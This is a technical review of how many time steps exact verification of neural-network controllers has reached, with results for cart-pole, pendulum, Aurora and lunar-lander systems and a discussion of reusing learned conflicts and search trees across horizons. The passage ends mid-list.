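*Towards Verification of Artificial Neural Networks* (Scheibler, Winterer and colleagues, 2015) reports early timings for a cart-and-pole system unrolled in steps of 20 milliseconds. The network used smooth activation functions instead of ReLUs. The SMT solver, iSAT3, narrows the interval of possible values for each variable and splits an interval when it can narrow no further. Each query was limited to 900 seconds and 8,000 megabytes of memory.

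In the standard encoding, each time step contained ten smaller physics updates, and the solver broke every formula into elementary operations. For a simple property about which states can be reached from a given range, one step took 2.1 seconds, two took 95 and three took 660. Four steps exceeded the time limit, and ten exceeded the memory limit after 136 seconds, with 16.7 million variables. A more complex property took 6.1 seconds for one step and 78 for two, then timed out at three.

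The simple property's variable count rose by about 70,000 per step, from 46,907 at one step to 187,804 at three. Solving time rose 46-fold with the second step and sevenfold with the third. These three times are too few, and their ratios too uneven, to establish exponential growth.

Scheibler and colleagues traced much of the slowness to how iSAT3 handled the encoding. The solver ignored small improvements to bounds, which left the intervals wider than necessary, and often processed variables in an order that made it repeat calculations. They added functions that calculate the force and next state directly, so the solver had to track only five main quantities per step.

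Three steps of the simple property then took 0.4 seconds instead of 660. Fifty steps took 3.0 seconds and 100 took 5.9, which is close to linear growth. Five hundred steps took 75 seconds, partly, it seems, because the solver needed 1,024-bit numbers instead of 128-bit ones to control rounding errors. The complex property took 3.8 seconds at five steps and only 1.7 at ten, the largest depth reported for it. The steep growth in the first experiment therefore came largely from the encoding.

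Hosseini and colleagues published a longer series in 2025. They tested a simulated lunar lander in wind, flown by a recurrent controller with two layers of 32 memory units. The property to verify was that the lander's tilt is less than π/30 radians after t steps, with a time limit of 10,000 seconds. They compared three methods. RNSVerify, from 2019, unrolls the recurrent network into an ordinary one. RMILP, from 2023, encodes the recurrent network directly as a MILP. Their new method tries bound propagation first and, if that fails, fixes the phases of all ReLUs that the bounds decide and then runs RMILP.

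| Steps | RNSVerify (s) | RMILP (s) | New method (s) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 23.1 | 5.8 | 0.0 |
| 2 | 195.3 | 12.5 | 0.1 |
| 3 | 413.8 | 25.6 | 0.2 |
| 4 | 1,728.7 | 49.1 | 33.3 |
| 5 | 8,648.9 | 77.7 | 50.4 |
| 6 | timeout | 92.9 | 73.1 |
| 7 | timeout | 147.6 | 100.7 |
| 8 | timeout | 335.9 | 193.4 |
| 9 | timeout | 776.0 | 234.8 |
| 10 | timeout | 1,392.0 | 396.2 |

The RMILP times fit an exponential well, with a growth factor of 1.77 per step. This fit accounts for about 98% of the variation in the logarithms of the times, compared with 90% for the best-fitting power of t. The growth factor for individual steps varies between 1.2 and 2.3. RNSVerify's times grew by an average factor of 4.4 per step, but it finished only five steps.

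The new method's first three results took almost no time because bound propagation alone was enough. From the fourth step on, its times fit an exponential with a factor of 1.51 per step, but growth proportional to t^2.7 fits nearly as well, and seven points are too few to tell the two apart. In a separate task with two or four agents and up to nine steps, Hosseini and colleagues describe the growth as "almost exponential" in the number of steps.

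If these rates continued, raising the time limit tenfold would add one or two steps to RNSVerify's provable horizon, about four to RMILP's, and five or six to the new method's.

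## How many steps exact unrolling has reached

Most published proofs that exactly encode every copy of the network cover one to ten steps. A few proofs go much further, but they involve systems with only two state variables, very simple properties, or methods that avoid copying the network.

### Three controllers and a one-hour limit

In an early experiment, Sotoudeh and Thakur (2019, *A Symbolic Neural Network Representation and its Application to Understanding*) ran two exact methods on the same controllers with the same time limit. They took the controllers, which were for a pendulum, a quadcopter and a satellite, from earlier research. Each system has two state variables and an affine environment update, so each new value is a weighted sum of the old values and the controller's output, plus a constant.

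The pendulum's angle and velocity both start between −0.35 and 0.35 and must stay between −0.5 and 0.5. Its controller originally used the smooth function tanh, which Sotoudeh and Thakur replaced with the piecewise-linear function min(max(x, −1), 1). A solver can then represent every step exactly, but the proofs apply only to the modified controller and to simplified physics without a sine term.

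One of the two methods was Reluplex, a 2017 SMT solver for ReLU networks. It needed a separate query for each step t to check whether any initial state leads to an unsafe state after exactly t steps. The query for step t contains t copies of the network, so checking K steps requires 1 + 2 + … + K = K(K + 1)/2 copies in total. Six steps require 21 copies, and 25 would require 325.

The shape of the unsafe region also adds work. Reluplex accepts only convex regions, but the pendulum's unsafe states surround a square of safe ones, so covering them takes at least four convex regions, one for each side of the square.

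With one hour, 16 processor cores and 16 gigabytes of memory, Reluplex verified 2 steps for the pendulum, 6 for the quadcopter and 4 for the satellite. The other method, which stores the exact reachable set after each step, verified 50 steps for the pendulum and found the violation at step 51. It verified 25 steps for the quadcopter and 13 for the satellite.

### Storing the exact reachable set

The stored-set method works with one copy of the network at a time. It computes every state the system can reach after one step, checks whether any of them are unsafe, and uses them as the initial set for the next step. The reachable set is a collection of polygons, each stored as a list of its corners.

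If no ReLU changes phase inside a polygon, the network and environment together act on it as an affine map. An affine map turns a polygon into another polygon, so the method only has to calculate where the corners go. If a ReLU's input is positive at some corners and negative at others, the method first cuts the polygon along the line where that input is zero.

Consider a toy system with position x and velocity v. The controller is u = −0.5 ReLU(x), and the updates are x′ = x + v and v′ = v + u. At the start, x lies between −1 and 1 and v between 0 and 1. The ReLU changes phase at x = 0, so the method cuts this rectangle into two squares:

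| Piece | Control | Corners before the step | Corners after the step |
|---|---|---|---|
| Left square | u = 0 | (−1, 0), (0, 0), (0, 1), (−1, 1) | (−1, 0), (0, 0), (1, 1), (0, 1) |
| Right square | u = −0.5x | (0, 0), (1, 0), (1, 1), (0, 1) | (0, 0), (1, −0.5), (2, 0.5), (1, 1) |

The two new parallelograms together are exactly the reachable set after one step. At the second step, only the left one contains both positive and negative values of x. Cutting it at x = 0 gives two triangles, for a total of three polygons. Two steps with one ReLU each have four phase patterns, but x cannot go from positive to negative here because the initial velocity is never negative. This pattern produces no polygon, but a solver working on the unrolled query has to rule it out.

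Sotoudeh and Thakur describe further ways to save work. Because the controller is the same at every step, the method can divide the safe region into polygons once and reuse the result. It can also ignore states that an earlier step covered. If a step produces no new states, the property holds for runs of any length.

Before running either method, they also shrank the initial set by removing states that return to it after one step whatever the controller does. This left a union of separate regions, which the stored-set method can handle directly. They give this as one reason for its advantage over Reluplex.

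The number of polygons can grow exponentially in the worst case, but it may be far smaller in practice. In another experiment, Sotoudeh and Thakur divided two-dimensional slices of an aircraft collision avoidance network's input space into polygons. The network has five hidden layers of 50 ReLUs and therefore 2²⁵⁰ conceivable phase patterns, but each slice contained only about 31,000 to 39,000 polygons, and the computation took 10 to 13 seconds. These figures are for a single run of the network. Over many steps the polygons can keep splitting, which may be why the satellite proof stopped at 13 steps.

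This efficient version of the method works only in two dimensions. A line through a convex polygon crosses its boundary at two points, so each cut adds at most two new corners, and one pass around the edges finds them. In higher dimensions, a cut can create many new corners, and the shapes have more corners to start with. A 12-dimensional box has 4,096 corners, compared with 4 for a rectangle.

Describing the sets by inequalities instead of corners makes cutting easy, because a cut adds just one inequality, but it makes applying an affine map harder. Sotoudeh and Thakur also found that rounding errors in this form can build up quickly when the calculation repeats.

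### Aurora and the sliding window

Amir and colleagues used Marabou, an extension of Reluplex, as the solver in their 2021 tool whiRL 2.0. Using a six-core desktop computer, they tested the tool on three networks that manage computing and communication systems. The deepest queries were about Aurora, the controller that sets how fast a computer sends data.

Aurora's input covers its last ten decisions, with three statistics for each: how the delay is changing, how it compares with the shortest delay so far, and how the sending rate compares with the rate at which data arrives. These 30 inputs feed one hidden layer of 48 ReLUs and a single output. A positive output raises the sending rate, and a negative output lowers it.

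Five separate copies of this network would have 150 inputs, but most of those inputs are duplicates. After each decision, a new entry joins the history and the oldest drops out, so the first copy reads entries 1 to 10, the second reads entries 2 to 11, and the fifth reads entries 5 to 14. In general, k copies read k + 9 distinct entries, or 3(k + 9) numbers, which gives 42 distinct inputs for k = 5. whiRL 2.0 requires the overlapping entries to match, which removes many impossible sequences from the search.

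Of the two induction queries described earlier, the one for excellent network conditions (k = 2) contained 96 ReLUs and took a few seconds, while the one for poor conditions (k = 5) contained 240 and took about 4.5 hours.

These times do not show how time grows with k, because the properties differ as well as the depths. Under excellent conditions, the ratio of the sending rate to the arrival rate is exactly 1 throughout, which leaves 22 of the 33 distinct inputs free to vary at k = 2. Under poor conditions, the ratio can take any value of 2 or more, so all 42 inputs can vary at k = 5.

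Later work also contradicts both proofs. In *Verification and Interpretation-Driven Safe Deep Reinforcement Learning Framework*, Yang, Zheng and Chen (2024) checked Aurora's properties with their own tool, Reinfier, and found that the poor-conditions property is false. They attribute the earlier result to an incorrect encoding of the property and say that whiRL's developers confirmed the mistake. They also list the excellent-conditions property as false, citing this as whiRL's own result, although it conflicts with the proof at k = 2. The slides for an October 2021 talk by Amir and colleagues add to the confusion by showing only depths of 1 and 2 for Aurora's properties.

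Neither proof should therefore count as an established guarantee for Aurora. The solver still took 4.5 hours on a query of that size, but a correct query could take a different amount of time.

Yang and colleagues also looked for conditions under which Aurora reliably slows down. They found that when delays stay close to their minimum, it lowers its rate at the next decision if the sending rate has been at least about 50 times the arrival rate throughout its history. They tested ratios up to 100. Checking this property takes only one run of the network, so it needs no unrolling.

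Aurora's copies are also more weakly linked than those in a typical closed-loop query. In the version that Yang and colleagues describe, each transition shifts the history by one entry, and apparently nothing connects the new entry to the network's last output. If so, the copies read overlapping inputs, but no copy's output affects the next copy's input. The fifth copy's bounds then need not be wider than the first's, so five steps of Aurora may be easier to verify than five steps of a pendulum with a similar network.

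### Proofs about a single run

The other two whiRL case studies needed only one copy of the network. Pensieve chooses the resolution for the next few seconds of a streamed video. Its network has 25 inputs and 384 neurons. When download conditions are poor, it should avoid the highest resolution, because the video may otherwise stop to load.

whiRL 1.0 had found no violation of this property but could not prove it. Amir and colleagues proved it with whiRL 2.0 in about 20 minutes, using k = 1. The proof assumes a particular buffer level and a particular resolution for the previous piece of video. It also assumes that the last eight pieces all took equally long to download. The download times run from 4 to 15 seconds in steps of 0.1, which makes 111 cases, and within each case only the number of remaining pieces varies freely. The proof therefore covers a narrow part of the network's input space,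 and it does not cover download times between those values.

DeepRM assigns waiting jobs to a computing cluster. Its 20-neuron network chooses between starting one of five jobs and waiting. Amir and colleagues proved within seconds that, if all five jobs are identical, the network always ranks starting job 2 above waiting, however busy the cluster is. It therefore never ranks waiting first in these cases, even when no resources are free and it should wait. The earlier tool had found individual counterexamples of this kind, and the proof establishes that the error occurs whenever the five jobs are identical and no resources are free.

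Robot navigation properties can take the same form. Marzari and colleagues give the example of a robot that should never choose to drive forward when its sensors detect an obstacle directly ahead. A verifier can check that choice in one run, even with some sensor noise, but proving that the robot never collides requires following its position over many steps.

whiRL 2.0 also uses one-run queries to search for invariants. whiRL 1.0 had found that Aurora sometimes lowers its rate under excellent conditions, so Amir and colleagues looked for a limit on how far it can lower the rate in one decision. The tool finds this limit in a few seconds by binary search, using the solver to check each candidate for violations. The limit is a weaker guarantee than the original property, but it applies whenever those conditions occur.

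### Recurrent networks

For a recurrent network, the horizon is the length of the input sequence. Its memory units store the values of some neurons from one run and feed them into the next. Jacoby, Barrett and Katz give a small example in *Verifying Recurrent Neural Networks using Invariant Inference*. One neuron computes

hₜ = ReLU(hₜ₋₁ + xₜ), with h₀ = 0

Inputs of 0.5, 1.5, −1 and −3 produce the values 0.5, 2, 1 and 0. To unroll the network, a verifier makes one copy for each input and connects the neuron in each copy to the neuron in the next. These connections replace the memory unit. If every input lies between −3 and 3, five copies are enough to prove that the output never exceeds 15 in the first five steps.

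Jacoby and colleagues avoid the copies by finding a formula that gives an upper bound on the memory at every step. They treat the memory as an ordinary input and add the time t as another input. In the example, the formula is that the memory is at most 3(t − 1) when the network reads input t.

The verifier first has to prove the formula. At t = 1 the memory is 0, so the formula holds. If it holds at time t, the neuron's new value is at most 3(t − 1) + 3 = 3t, which is the formula's limit for time t + 1. The formula therefore holds at every step, and the verifier can use it to prove the property. For t up to 5, the memory is at most 12 and the input at most 3, so the output is at most 15. Each proof uses a single copy of the network, so increasing the number of steps from 5 to 500 would not make either query larger.

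The tool has to find the number 3 by itself. With a smaller number, the formula may be false, and with a larger one, it may be true but too loose to prove the property. For one memory unit, the tool can find a suitable number by binary search. When a layer has several memory units, their limits depend on each other, so the tool finds them together by solving a MILP. This MILP normally includes every time step, but it covers only one layer at a time, and solving it was never the slowest part in the experiments.

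Jacoby and colleagues tested the method on networks that identify speakers from their voices. For each test, they fixed an input, let it change by up to 0.01 at every step, and checked whether the second most likely speaker could overtake the most likely one. They compared their tool with RNSVerify, which unrolls the network, on a small network with one hidden layer. Both tools proved every property in the main comparison, but RNSVerify's running time rose much faster with sequence length. In a separate test with 180 steps, their tool finished in 2.5 seconds, while RNSVerify had not finished after 24 hours.

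The method was less conclusive on six larger networks, each with about 220 neurons and one or two recurrent layers of 2, 4 or 8 memory units. Jacoby and colleagues ran 2,850 queries on sequences of 2 to 20 steps. The median query took 5.4 seconds and the longest took 5,701. The tool proved the property in 1,919 queries (67%). In the other 931, the result did not show whether the network was vulnerable or the formulas were too loose.

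It also proved fewer properties for longer sequences. The bounds on the memory grow linearly over time, while the actual values usually grow little. A complete verifier run on the unrolled network would eventually settle all 2,850 queries, but perhaps not in a reasonable time.

Speaker recognition is also an easier setting than control. The recording doesn't depend on the network's output, so errors cannot feed back through an environment. The changes to the input are small, so many ReLUs probably stay active or stay inactive across all of them. In the lunar lander task that Hosseini and colleagues tested, the controller's output does affect its later inputs, and RNSVerify finished only five steps within 10,000 seconds.

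### Horizons in 2025 and 2026

The 2025 lunar lander experiment gives some of the most recent exact horizons. RMILP and the method that tries bound propagation first both reached ten steps well within the time limit, so ten is only a lower bound on their provable horizons.

If the growth measured so far continued, RMILP would reach the time limit after about 13 steps. The newer method would stop at about 17 steps if its times kept growing exponentially, or at about 33 if they grew in proportion to t^2.7.

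Many well-known complete verifiers have no published horizon on standard benchmarks, because those benchmarks do not measure it. In their 2026 survey, Marzari and colleagues classify Marabou, NeuralSAT and α,β-CROWN as single-step tools. The survey's speed comparison includes controllers for a cart with a pole and a lunar lander, but it only tests whether one decision stays the same when the sensor readings change slightly. An engineer can still give these tools an unrolled network, but the benchmark results don't show how many unrolled steps they could handle.

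Tools that enclose the reachable set have reached longer horizons on harder systems; OvertPoly, for example, completed the 50-step vehicle benchmark. These tools use approximations, so their horizons do not belong in a list of exact ones.

### The published figures together

The table lists the main exact results and the disputed Aurora proofs. Times marked "limit" are the time allowed for a query, and the others are how long the proof took.

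| Year | System and network | Property | Method | Time | Steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2015 | Cart and pole, smooth activation functions | Which states the system can reach | iSAT3, standard encoding | 900 s limit | 3 |
| 2015 | Same | Same | iSAT3, improved encoding | 75 s | 500 |
| 2019 | Pendulum, 2 state variables | Stays in safe region | Reluplex | 1 h limit | 2 |
| 2019 | Same | Same | Stored sets | 1 h limit | 50, then a violation |
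| 2019 | Quadcopter, 2 state variables | Stays in safe region | Reluplex | 1 h limit | 6 |
| 2019 | Same | Same | Stored sets | 1 h limit | 25 |
| 2019 | Satellite, 2 state variables | Stays in safe region | Reluplex | 1 h limit | 4 |
| 2019 | Same | Same | Stored sets | 1 h limit | 13 |
| 2021 | Aurora, 48 ReLUs | Eventually raises its rate | whiRL 2.0 | A few seconds | 2 (disputed) |
| 2021 | Same | Eventually lowers its rate | whiRL 2.0 | About 4.5 h | 5 (found false) |
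| 2021 | Pensieve, 384 neurons | Avoids highest resolution | whiRL 2.0 | About 20 min | 1 |
| 2021 | DeepRM, 20 neurons | Prefers job 2 to waiting | whiRL 2.0 | A few seconds | 1 |
| 2024 | Linear system, 60 ReLUs | Farthest state in one direction | MILP with exact bounds | 1 h limit, plus bounding | 4 |
| 2025 | Lunar lander, 64 memory units | Tilt stays small | RNSVerify | 10,000 s limit | 5 |
| 2025 | Same | Same | RMILP | 1,392 s | 10 |
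| 2025 | Same | Same | Bound propagation, then RMILP | 396 s | 10 |

The 500-step result from 2015 and the 10-step result from 2025 are not directly comparable, so the table doesn't show that horizons shrank. The 500-step result concerns a simple property, and the running time of Scheibler and colleagues' interval-based solver depends on different factors from that of a solver that chooses ReLU phases.

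Only some of these step counts show where a tool reached its limit. Reluplex ran out of time on all three of its systems. Sosnin and Tsay chose to stop at four steps, so their result doesn't show how much further the solver could have gone.

The whiRL figures for Aurora and Pensieve are induction depths, and the DeepRM result concerns a single decision, so none of them is a horizon, even apart from the errors.

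Computers, solvers and the length of a time step also changed over the decade, so the safest comparisons are between methods tested on the same system with the same limit. In these comparisons, storing exact sets extended the horizon about 3-fold for the satellite, 4-fold for the quadcopter and at least 25-fold for the pendulum. Replacing RNSVerify with RMILP at least doubled the horizon for the lunar lander.

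## Reusing earlier work when the horizon is extended

Engineers usually start with a small number of steps, k, and increase it until they find a violation or the solver runs out of time. *SAT-solving in practice*, by Claessen, Een and colleagues, describes this routine for bounded model checking, a standard method in chip design that searches the first k steps for a bad state. Each new query repeats most of the previous one, so a solver that starts from scratch redoes much of the same work. In whiRL 2.0, Amir and colleagues raise k when a query is inconclusive, but they treat the verifier as a black box, so its intermediate results aren't reused in the next query.

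### What stays true with one more step

Let Pₖ be the initial condition and the k transitions of the k-step query, without its bad-state condition. The (k+1)-step query contains Pₖ, one new transition, and a bad-state condition with one more option, B(xₖ₊₁). This new option can allow values of x₀ to xₖ that the k-step query ruled out, whereas the new transition can only restrict them further or leave them unchanged.

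Neuron bounds derived from Pₖ stay valid when the horizon is extended, because the first k steps of any longer trajectory are themselves a k-step trajectory. Only the neurons in the new copy need new bounds. The exceptions are bounds that the verifier tightened by assuming that a bad state occurs, and bounds that hold only inside one branch of the search.

The proof that no bad state occurs by step k can also be reused. If a solution of the longer query had a bad state at step k or earlier, its first k + 1 states would satisfy the k-step query, which the solver has already shown to be unsatisfiable. The new query can therefore restrict the bad state to step k + 1 and add the constraint that x₀ to xₖ are not bad.

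Learned conflicts, which are combinations of ReLU phases that the solver has shown to be impossible, can't always be reused. If the proof of a conflict used only Pₖ, the conflict still holds, because the longer query contains every premise of that proof. If the proof also used the old bad-state condition, the conflict may be false in the longer query.

The system x′ = x + ReLU(x) doubles positive states and leaves the others unchanged. Suppose x₀ lies between −1 and 1, and a state is bad if x ≥ 3. Then x₁ is at most 2, so the query for k = 1 is unsatisfiable. A solver that splits on the ReLU records two conflicts. The ReLU cannot be active, because x₁ would be at most 2, and it cannot be inactive, because x₁ would be at most 0.

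With two steps, x₀ = 0.9 leads to the bad state x₂ = 3.6, with the first copy's ReLU active. A solver that had kept the first conflict would discard this counterexample and report a false proof.

Every completed proof contains at least one conflict that does not carry over to longer horizons. When a solver proves a query unsatisfiable by splitting on phases, its conflicts together rule out every combination of phases. If all of them carried over, the solver could declare every longer query unsatisfiable without further search, whatever the property.

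### Clause reuse in hardware verification

A SAT solver decides whether a formula over true-or-false variables has a solution. The formula is a list of clauses, each of which joins a few alternatives with "or". Modern solvers learn new clauses from their failures, as in this small example adapted from Shtrichman (2001), in *Pruning Techniques for the SAT-Based Bounded Model Checking Problem*:

(¬a ∨ b), (¬a ∨ c ∨ e), (¬b ∨ d), (¬c ∨ ¬d)

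Suppose e is false and the solver tries making a true. The first two clauses then force b and c to be true. The third requires d to be true and the fourth requires it to be false, so the solver learns the clause (¬a ∨ e) and will not try that combination again.

Shtrichman's method for passing such clauses from depth k to depth k + 1 first marks every clause except the bad-state clause. When the solver learns a new clause, it marks that clause too if all the clauses that led to the conflict are marked. Every marked clause follows from the part of the formula that the two depths share, so the next query can include it.

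Shtrichman tried solving the shared part on its own and keeping every clause the solver learned. This produced few clauses, because the shared part only describes normal behaviour and the solver finds a solution almost at once.

Een and Sörensson (2003), in *Temporal Induction by Incremental SAT Solving*, removed the need for marks with a small change to the solver. Yin, He and colleagues (2014) explain in *Clause Replication and Reuse in Incremental Temporal Induction* that the solver treats certain facts as temporary assumptions. Let bₖ stand for "state k is bad". The solver assumes bₖ for one query instead of adding it to the formula permanently. Any learned clause that depends on the assumption contains ¬bₖ, so it means "if state k is bad, then …". That remains true at every greater depth, so the solver can keep all its clauses. In the doubling example, the troublesome conflict would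 yield the clause "if x₁ is bad, the first ReLU is not active", which causes no error when x₂ is the bad state.

Schrammel, Kroening and colleagues (2014) added incremental solving to the model checker CBMC and cut running times on large industrial programs by about a factor of ten (*Incremental Bounded Model Checking for Embedded Software*).

### Shifting a clause to another step

Because the transition rule is the same at every step, a clause learned about steps 1 and 2 may also hold for steps 7 and 8. Yin and colleagues prove this by renaming the time indices. If a set of clauses implies another clause, adding the same number to every time index turns the proof into a proof of the shifted clause. The shifted proof is useful only if the longer formula contains all its premises.

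The transitions meet this requirement as long as they stay within the horizon, but the initial condition does not, because the query contains I(x₀) but generally not I(x₃). In the doubling system, a ReLU cannot be active in the first copy and inactive in the second, because a positive x₀ gives a positive x₁. This uses only the transition, so it holds for any two neighbouring copies. But the bound x₀ ≤ 1 comes from the initial set. Shifted by one step, it becomes x₁ ≤ 1, which is false because x₁ can reach 2. The verifier therefore cannot safely shift conflicts whose proofs rely on such bounds.

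Systems that never leave their initial set, such as the tent map on [0, 1], are an exception. Every state they reach is a permitted starting state, so bounds and conflicts derived from the initial set hold from any step onward.

Shtrichman finds the clauses that can move by leaving the initial condition and the bad-state clause unmarked and recording the earliest and latest steps that each proof uses. In one example, the learned clause involves only steps 1 and 2, but its proof extends to step 3. In a five-step query, the clause can therefore move one step back or up to two steps forward, since a shift of three would require a sixth step.

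Yin and colleagues avoid this bookkeeping by treating the initial condition and the transitions as assumptions too. The solver can then shift every learned clause to other time steps. A clause that depends on the initial set becomes "if state m is in the initial set, then …", which is true but doesn't help the solver when state m is outside that set.

Shtrichman tested reuse and shifting on 15 hardware designs from IBM. Six became at least 50% faster to verify, seven were so easy that the techniques made little difference, and two timed out with every method. One of the harder designs had no violation at any depth that the solver could settle within its limit of 20,000 seconds:

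| Depth k | No reuse (s) | Reuse (s) | Reuse and shifting (s) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 14 | 10 | 10 | 13 |
| 15 | 91 | 58 | 48 |
| 16 | 192 | 155 | 214 |
| 17 | timeout | about 16,000 | 6,211 |
| 18 | timeout | timeout | timeout |

Reuse extended the provable horizon from 16 steps to 17. Shifting made the proof of step 17 much faster but did not extend the horizon further. A variant that alternated between two search strategies from one depth to the next proved step 17 in 4,219 seconds, apparently because clauses learned under one strategy pruned more of the search under the other.

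Neural network queries combine true-or-false phases with real-valued neurons, and clause shifting can handle that combination. Fränzle and Herde (2005) built it into HySat, a tool for systems that mix logical switches with linear arithmetic. They report in *Efficient Proof Engines for Bounded Model Checking of Hybrid Systems* that such optimizations were crucial to HySat's performance.

A trained controller adds another difficulty. Without the initial set, the state could take any real values, so most ReLUs would be undecided and the solver could prove few conflicts. The earlier safety proofs partly solve this. If no bad state occurs by step k, then x₀ to xₖ all lie in the safe region. For a pendulum whose angle and velocity must stay between −0.5 and 0.5, this gives the same finite bounds at each of those steps. The solver could shift any conflict proved from these bounds and the transitions,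 as long as the shifted proof uses no state after step k. However, the safe region is often much larger than the reachable set, so the bounds would be looser and the solver would find fewer conflicts.

### Learned conflicts in Marabou

In *Incremental Neural Network Verification via Learned Conflicts*, Elsaleh, Davis and colleagues (2026) added clause reuse to Marabou, a complete neural network verifier. The method can work with any verifier that uses branch and bound.

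Marabou keeps a list of the ReLU phases it has fixed on the current search branch. If bound propagation shows that no input fits both that list and the query, Marabou discards the branch. It also records the list as a conflict, unless it has already stored a shorter conflict made up of some of the same phases. It stores each conflict under the query that produced it.

These conflicts can be reused for a later query if it refines the earlier one. This means that both queries concern the same network, and that the later query's input region and region of undesired outputs each lie within the earlier one's. Reuse is sound because any input that satisfied the later query with the forbidden phases would also satisfy the earlier query with those phases, which Marabou has already ruled out.

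The SAT solver CaDiCaL manages the inherited conflicts. After each round of bound propagation, Marabou passes it the phases fixed so far. If they contradict the stored conflicts, Marabou discards the branch. CaDiCaL can also deduce further phases. For example, if a conflict rules out ReLUs 1, 2 and 3 all being active, and the first two are active on this branch, the third must be inactive. Marabou adds this phase as a linear constraint, which can tighten its bounds.

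Elsaleh and colleagues tested the method on three tasks. In the first, Marabou used a form of binary search to find the largest change to an image of a handwritten digit that cannot alter a network's classification. Each query inherited conflicts only from queries that had allowed larger changes. Average time per image fell from 315.6 to 233.5 seconds, a 1.35-fold speedup, and the number of images solved within the time limit rose from 160 to 185 out of 1,000.

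The second task involved a Lyapunov certificate for a spacecraft docking controller with four state variables. Whenever a query timed out, Marabou cut its input region in half, and both halves inherited the conflicts learned so far. Of the 680 test queries, 189 needed no splitting and so could not benefit from conflict reuse. For the other 491, average time fell from 84.1 to 43.9 seconds, a speedup of 1.92. Marabou solved all 491 with conflict reuse and 489 without it.

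The third task was to find a small set of pixels that is enough to determine a network's classification of a traffic sign. Only 70 of 1,000 images produced conflicts that a later query could use. For these 70, the average set shrank from 848.5 pixels to 844.2. Recording conflicts sometimes slowed the search slightly for about the first 20 seconds, before reuse began to help.

In the digit task, Marabou recorded about 107 conflicts per image, but inherited conflicts closed a branch or fixed a phase only about eight times. One likely reason is that Marabou stores every phase on the branch, including those that did not contribute to the contradiction. A conflict with 20 phases applies only when a later branch matches at least 19 of them. Elsaleh and colleagues leave the search for shorter conflicts to future work.

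None of the three tasks extends a horizon. A k-step unrolling and a (k+1)-step unrolling are different networks, so the theorem does not apply to them as stated. Building one large network that outputs every state would let all the queries use the same network, but the region of undesired outputs would grow with each added step. The shorter query would therefore refine the longer one, so conflicts from a 20-step query could be reused in a 10-step query, but not the reverse.

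Adapting the method to longer horizons would require Marabou to track whether each conflict depends on the bad-state condition, as Shtrichman does with marks. At a fixed depth, the theorem applies without changes, so an engineer who splits or shrinks the initial set of a 10-step query can reuse conflicts from the original query. Yang and colleagues designed Reinfier to vary a number in a property until the verdict changes. In searches where each change only narrows the permitted inputs, the stricter queries can also reuse conflicts from the looser ones.

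### Reusing the search tree

A solver can also keep the order of its splits without keeping the conclusions. *Incremental Verification of Neural Networks* (Ugare, Banerjee and colleagues, 2023) presents IVAN, a tool that does this when developers update a network's weights, for instance to make it run faster. IVAN stores the tree of cases from the original proof and starts the new proof from it.

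In a small example with four ReLUs, the original proof takes nine bound calculations, one for each node of the tree. The updated network has the same ReLUs, so checking only the five cases at the ends of the branches still covers every input. IVAN also removes splits that helped little in the original proof, which reduces the number of calculations to three. The average speedup over the baselines was 2.4x for image classifiers and 3.8x for aircraft collision avoidance networks, with a maximum of 43x.

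*Incremental Satisfiability Modulo Theory for Verification of Deep Neural Networks* (2023) takes a similar approach with Reluplex, again for networks that differ only in their weights. Elsaleh and colleagues also describe FANC, a 2022 tool that transfers proofs between approximate versions of a network by reusing the regions computed during bound propagation.

In principle, a (k+1)-step query could start from the k-step tree. The old cases still cover every possibility, though the conclusions about them may no longer hold, so the solver could recompute the bounds for each case and split further where necessary. But a tree with a million cases would require a million bound calculations before any new split, and some of the old splits might be irrelevant to whether a bad state is reachable at the new step. Ugare and colleagues tested reuse after changing a network's weights, but did not test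 it after adding copies of the network.

Control engineers have moved search trees through time for planning rather than verification. A model predictive controller makes a new plan after every action. If the system involves on-off choices, each plan requires a new branch-and-bound search, which can mean solving millions of smaller problems, according to *Warm Start of Mixed-Integer Programs for Model Predictive Control of Hybrid Systems* (2019). *Tailored Presolve Techniques in Branch-and-Bound Method for Fast Mixed-Integer Optimal Control Applications* (2022) reuses the previous tree by shifting it one step and dropping the splits for the interval that has passed.

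Reuse saves work in planning because the planning window moves forward without getting longer. The previous plan, shifted by one step, may also give the solver a good first solution, which lets it discard worse options early. A safety proof succeeds when its query has no solution, so it leaves no solution to reuse.

The stored-set method in *A Symbolic Neural Network Representation* reuses earlier work at every step, because each step starts from the exact reachable set of the previous step.

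### How many steps a speedup adds

If solving time grows by a factor g with each step, a solver that becomes s times faster gains log s / log g steps on average. With g = 3, a 1.9-fold speedup adds 0.58 steps. Since the horizon is a whole number, the tool proves one more step in somewhat more than half of cases and gains nothing in the rest.

The table applies this to several speedups from this section, using the growth rates fitted earlier to the lunar lander times of RNSVerify and RMILP. None of the speedups comes from lunar lander queries, so the results only illustrate the scale of the effect.

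| Speedup | Steps added at 4.4× per step (RNSVerify) | At 3× per step | At 1.77× per step (RMILP) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.9 (best average in Marabou) | 0.4 | 0.6 | 1.1 |
| 10 (incremental CBMC) | 1.6 | 2.1 | 4.0 |
| 43 (IVAN's best single case) | 2.5 | 3.4 | 6.6 |

Avoiding repeated work at earlier depths also saves a limited amount of time. If each depth takes three times as long as the one before, all the earlier queries together take about half as long as the last one, so eliminating them entirely would cut the total time by only about a third. The same applies to neuron bounds when the newest copy takes the longest to bound.

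Reuse changes the growth rate only if it saves a larger share of the work at each new depth. Shtrichman's hard design shows no clear sign of this. With reuse, the time still rose about a hundredfold between depths 16 and 17.

Shifted conflicts change the growth rate in the doubling system. Using two copies and the transition alone, a solver can prove that an active ReLU cannot precede an inactive one in the next copy, and that an inactive ReLU cannot precede an active one. It can then shift both conflicts to every later pair of copies. Fixing the ReLU's phase in the first copy therefore fixes it in all the others, so k copies have two cases instead of 2ᵏ. A controller with 50 ReLUs per copy would need many such conflicts, all provable without the initial set. Elsaleh and colleagues did not measure how often trained controllers have such conflicts, because their queries did not link copies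 of a network across time steps.

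## Replacing each step by an enclosing set

An unrolled query takes so long to solve because the solver has to consider many copies of the network together. Concrete reachability works with one copy at a time. After each step, the verifier computes an enclosing set, a simple shape that contains every state the system could be in, and starts the next step from that shape alone.

The stored-set method of Sotoudeh and Thakur also moves forward one step at a time, but it keeps the exact reachable set. Schilling and Zimmermann point out in *The Reachability Problem for Neural-Network Control Systems* that a ReLU network turns a polyhedron (a region with flat sides) into a finite union of polyhedra. Concrete reachability covers this union with one shape. This keeps the description small, but the shape usually includes states that the system can't reach.

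### The algorithm

Entesari and Fazlyab (2022), in *Automated Reachability Analysis of Neural Network-Controlled Systems via Adaptive Polytopes*, describe the general procedure, which comes to four steps:

1. Let S₀ be the initial set.
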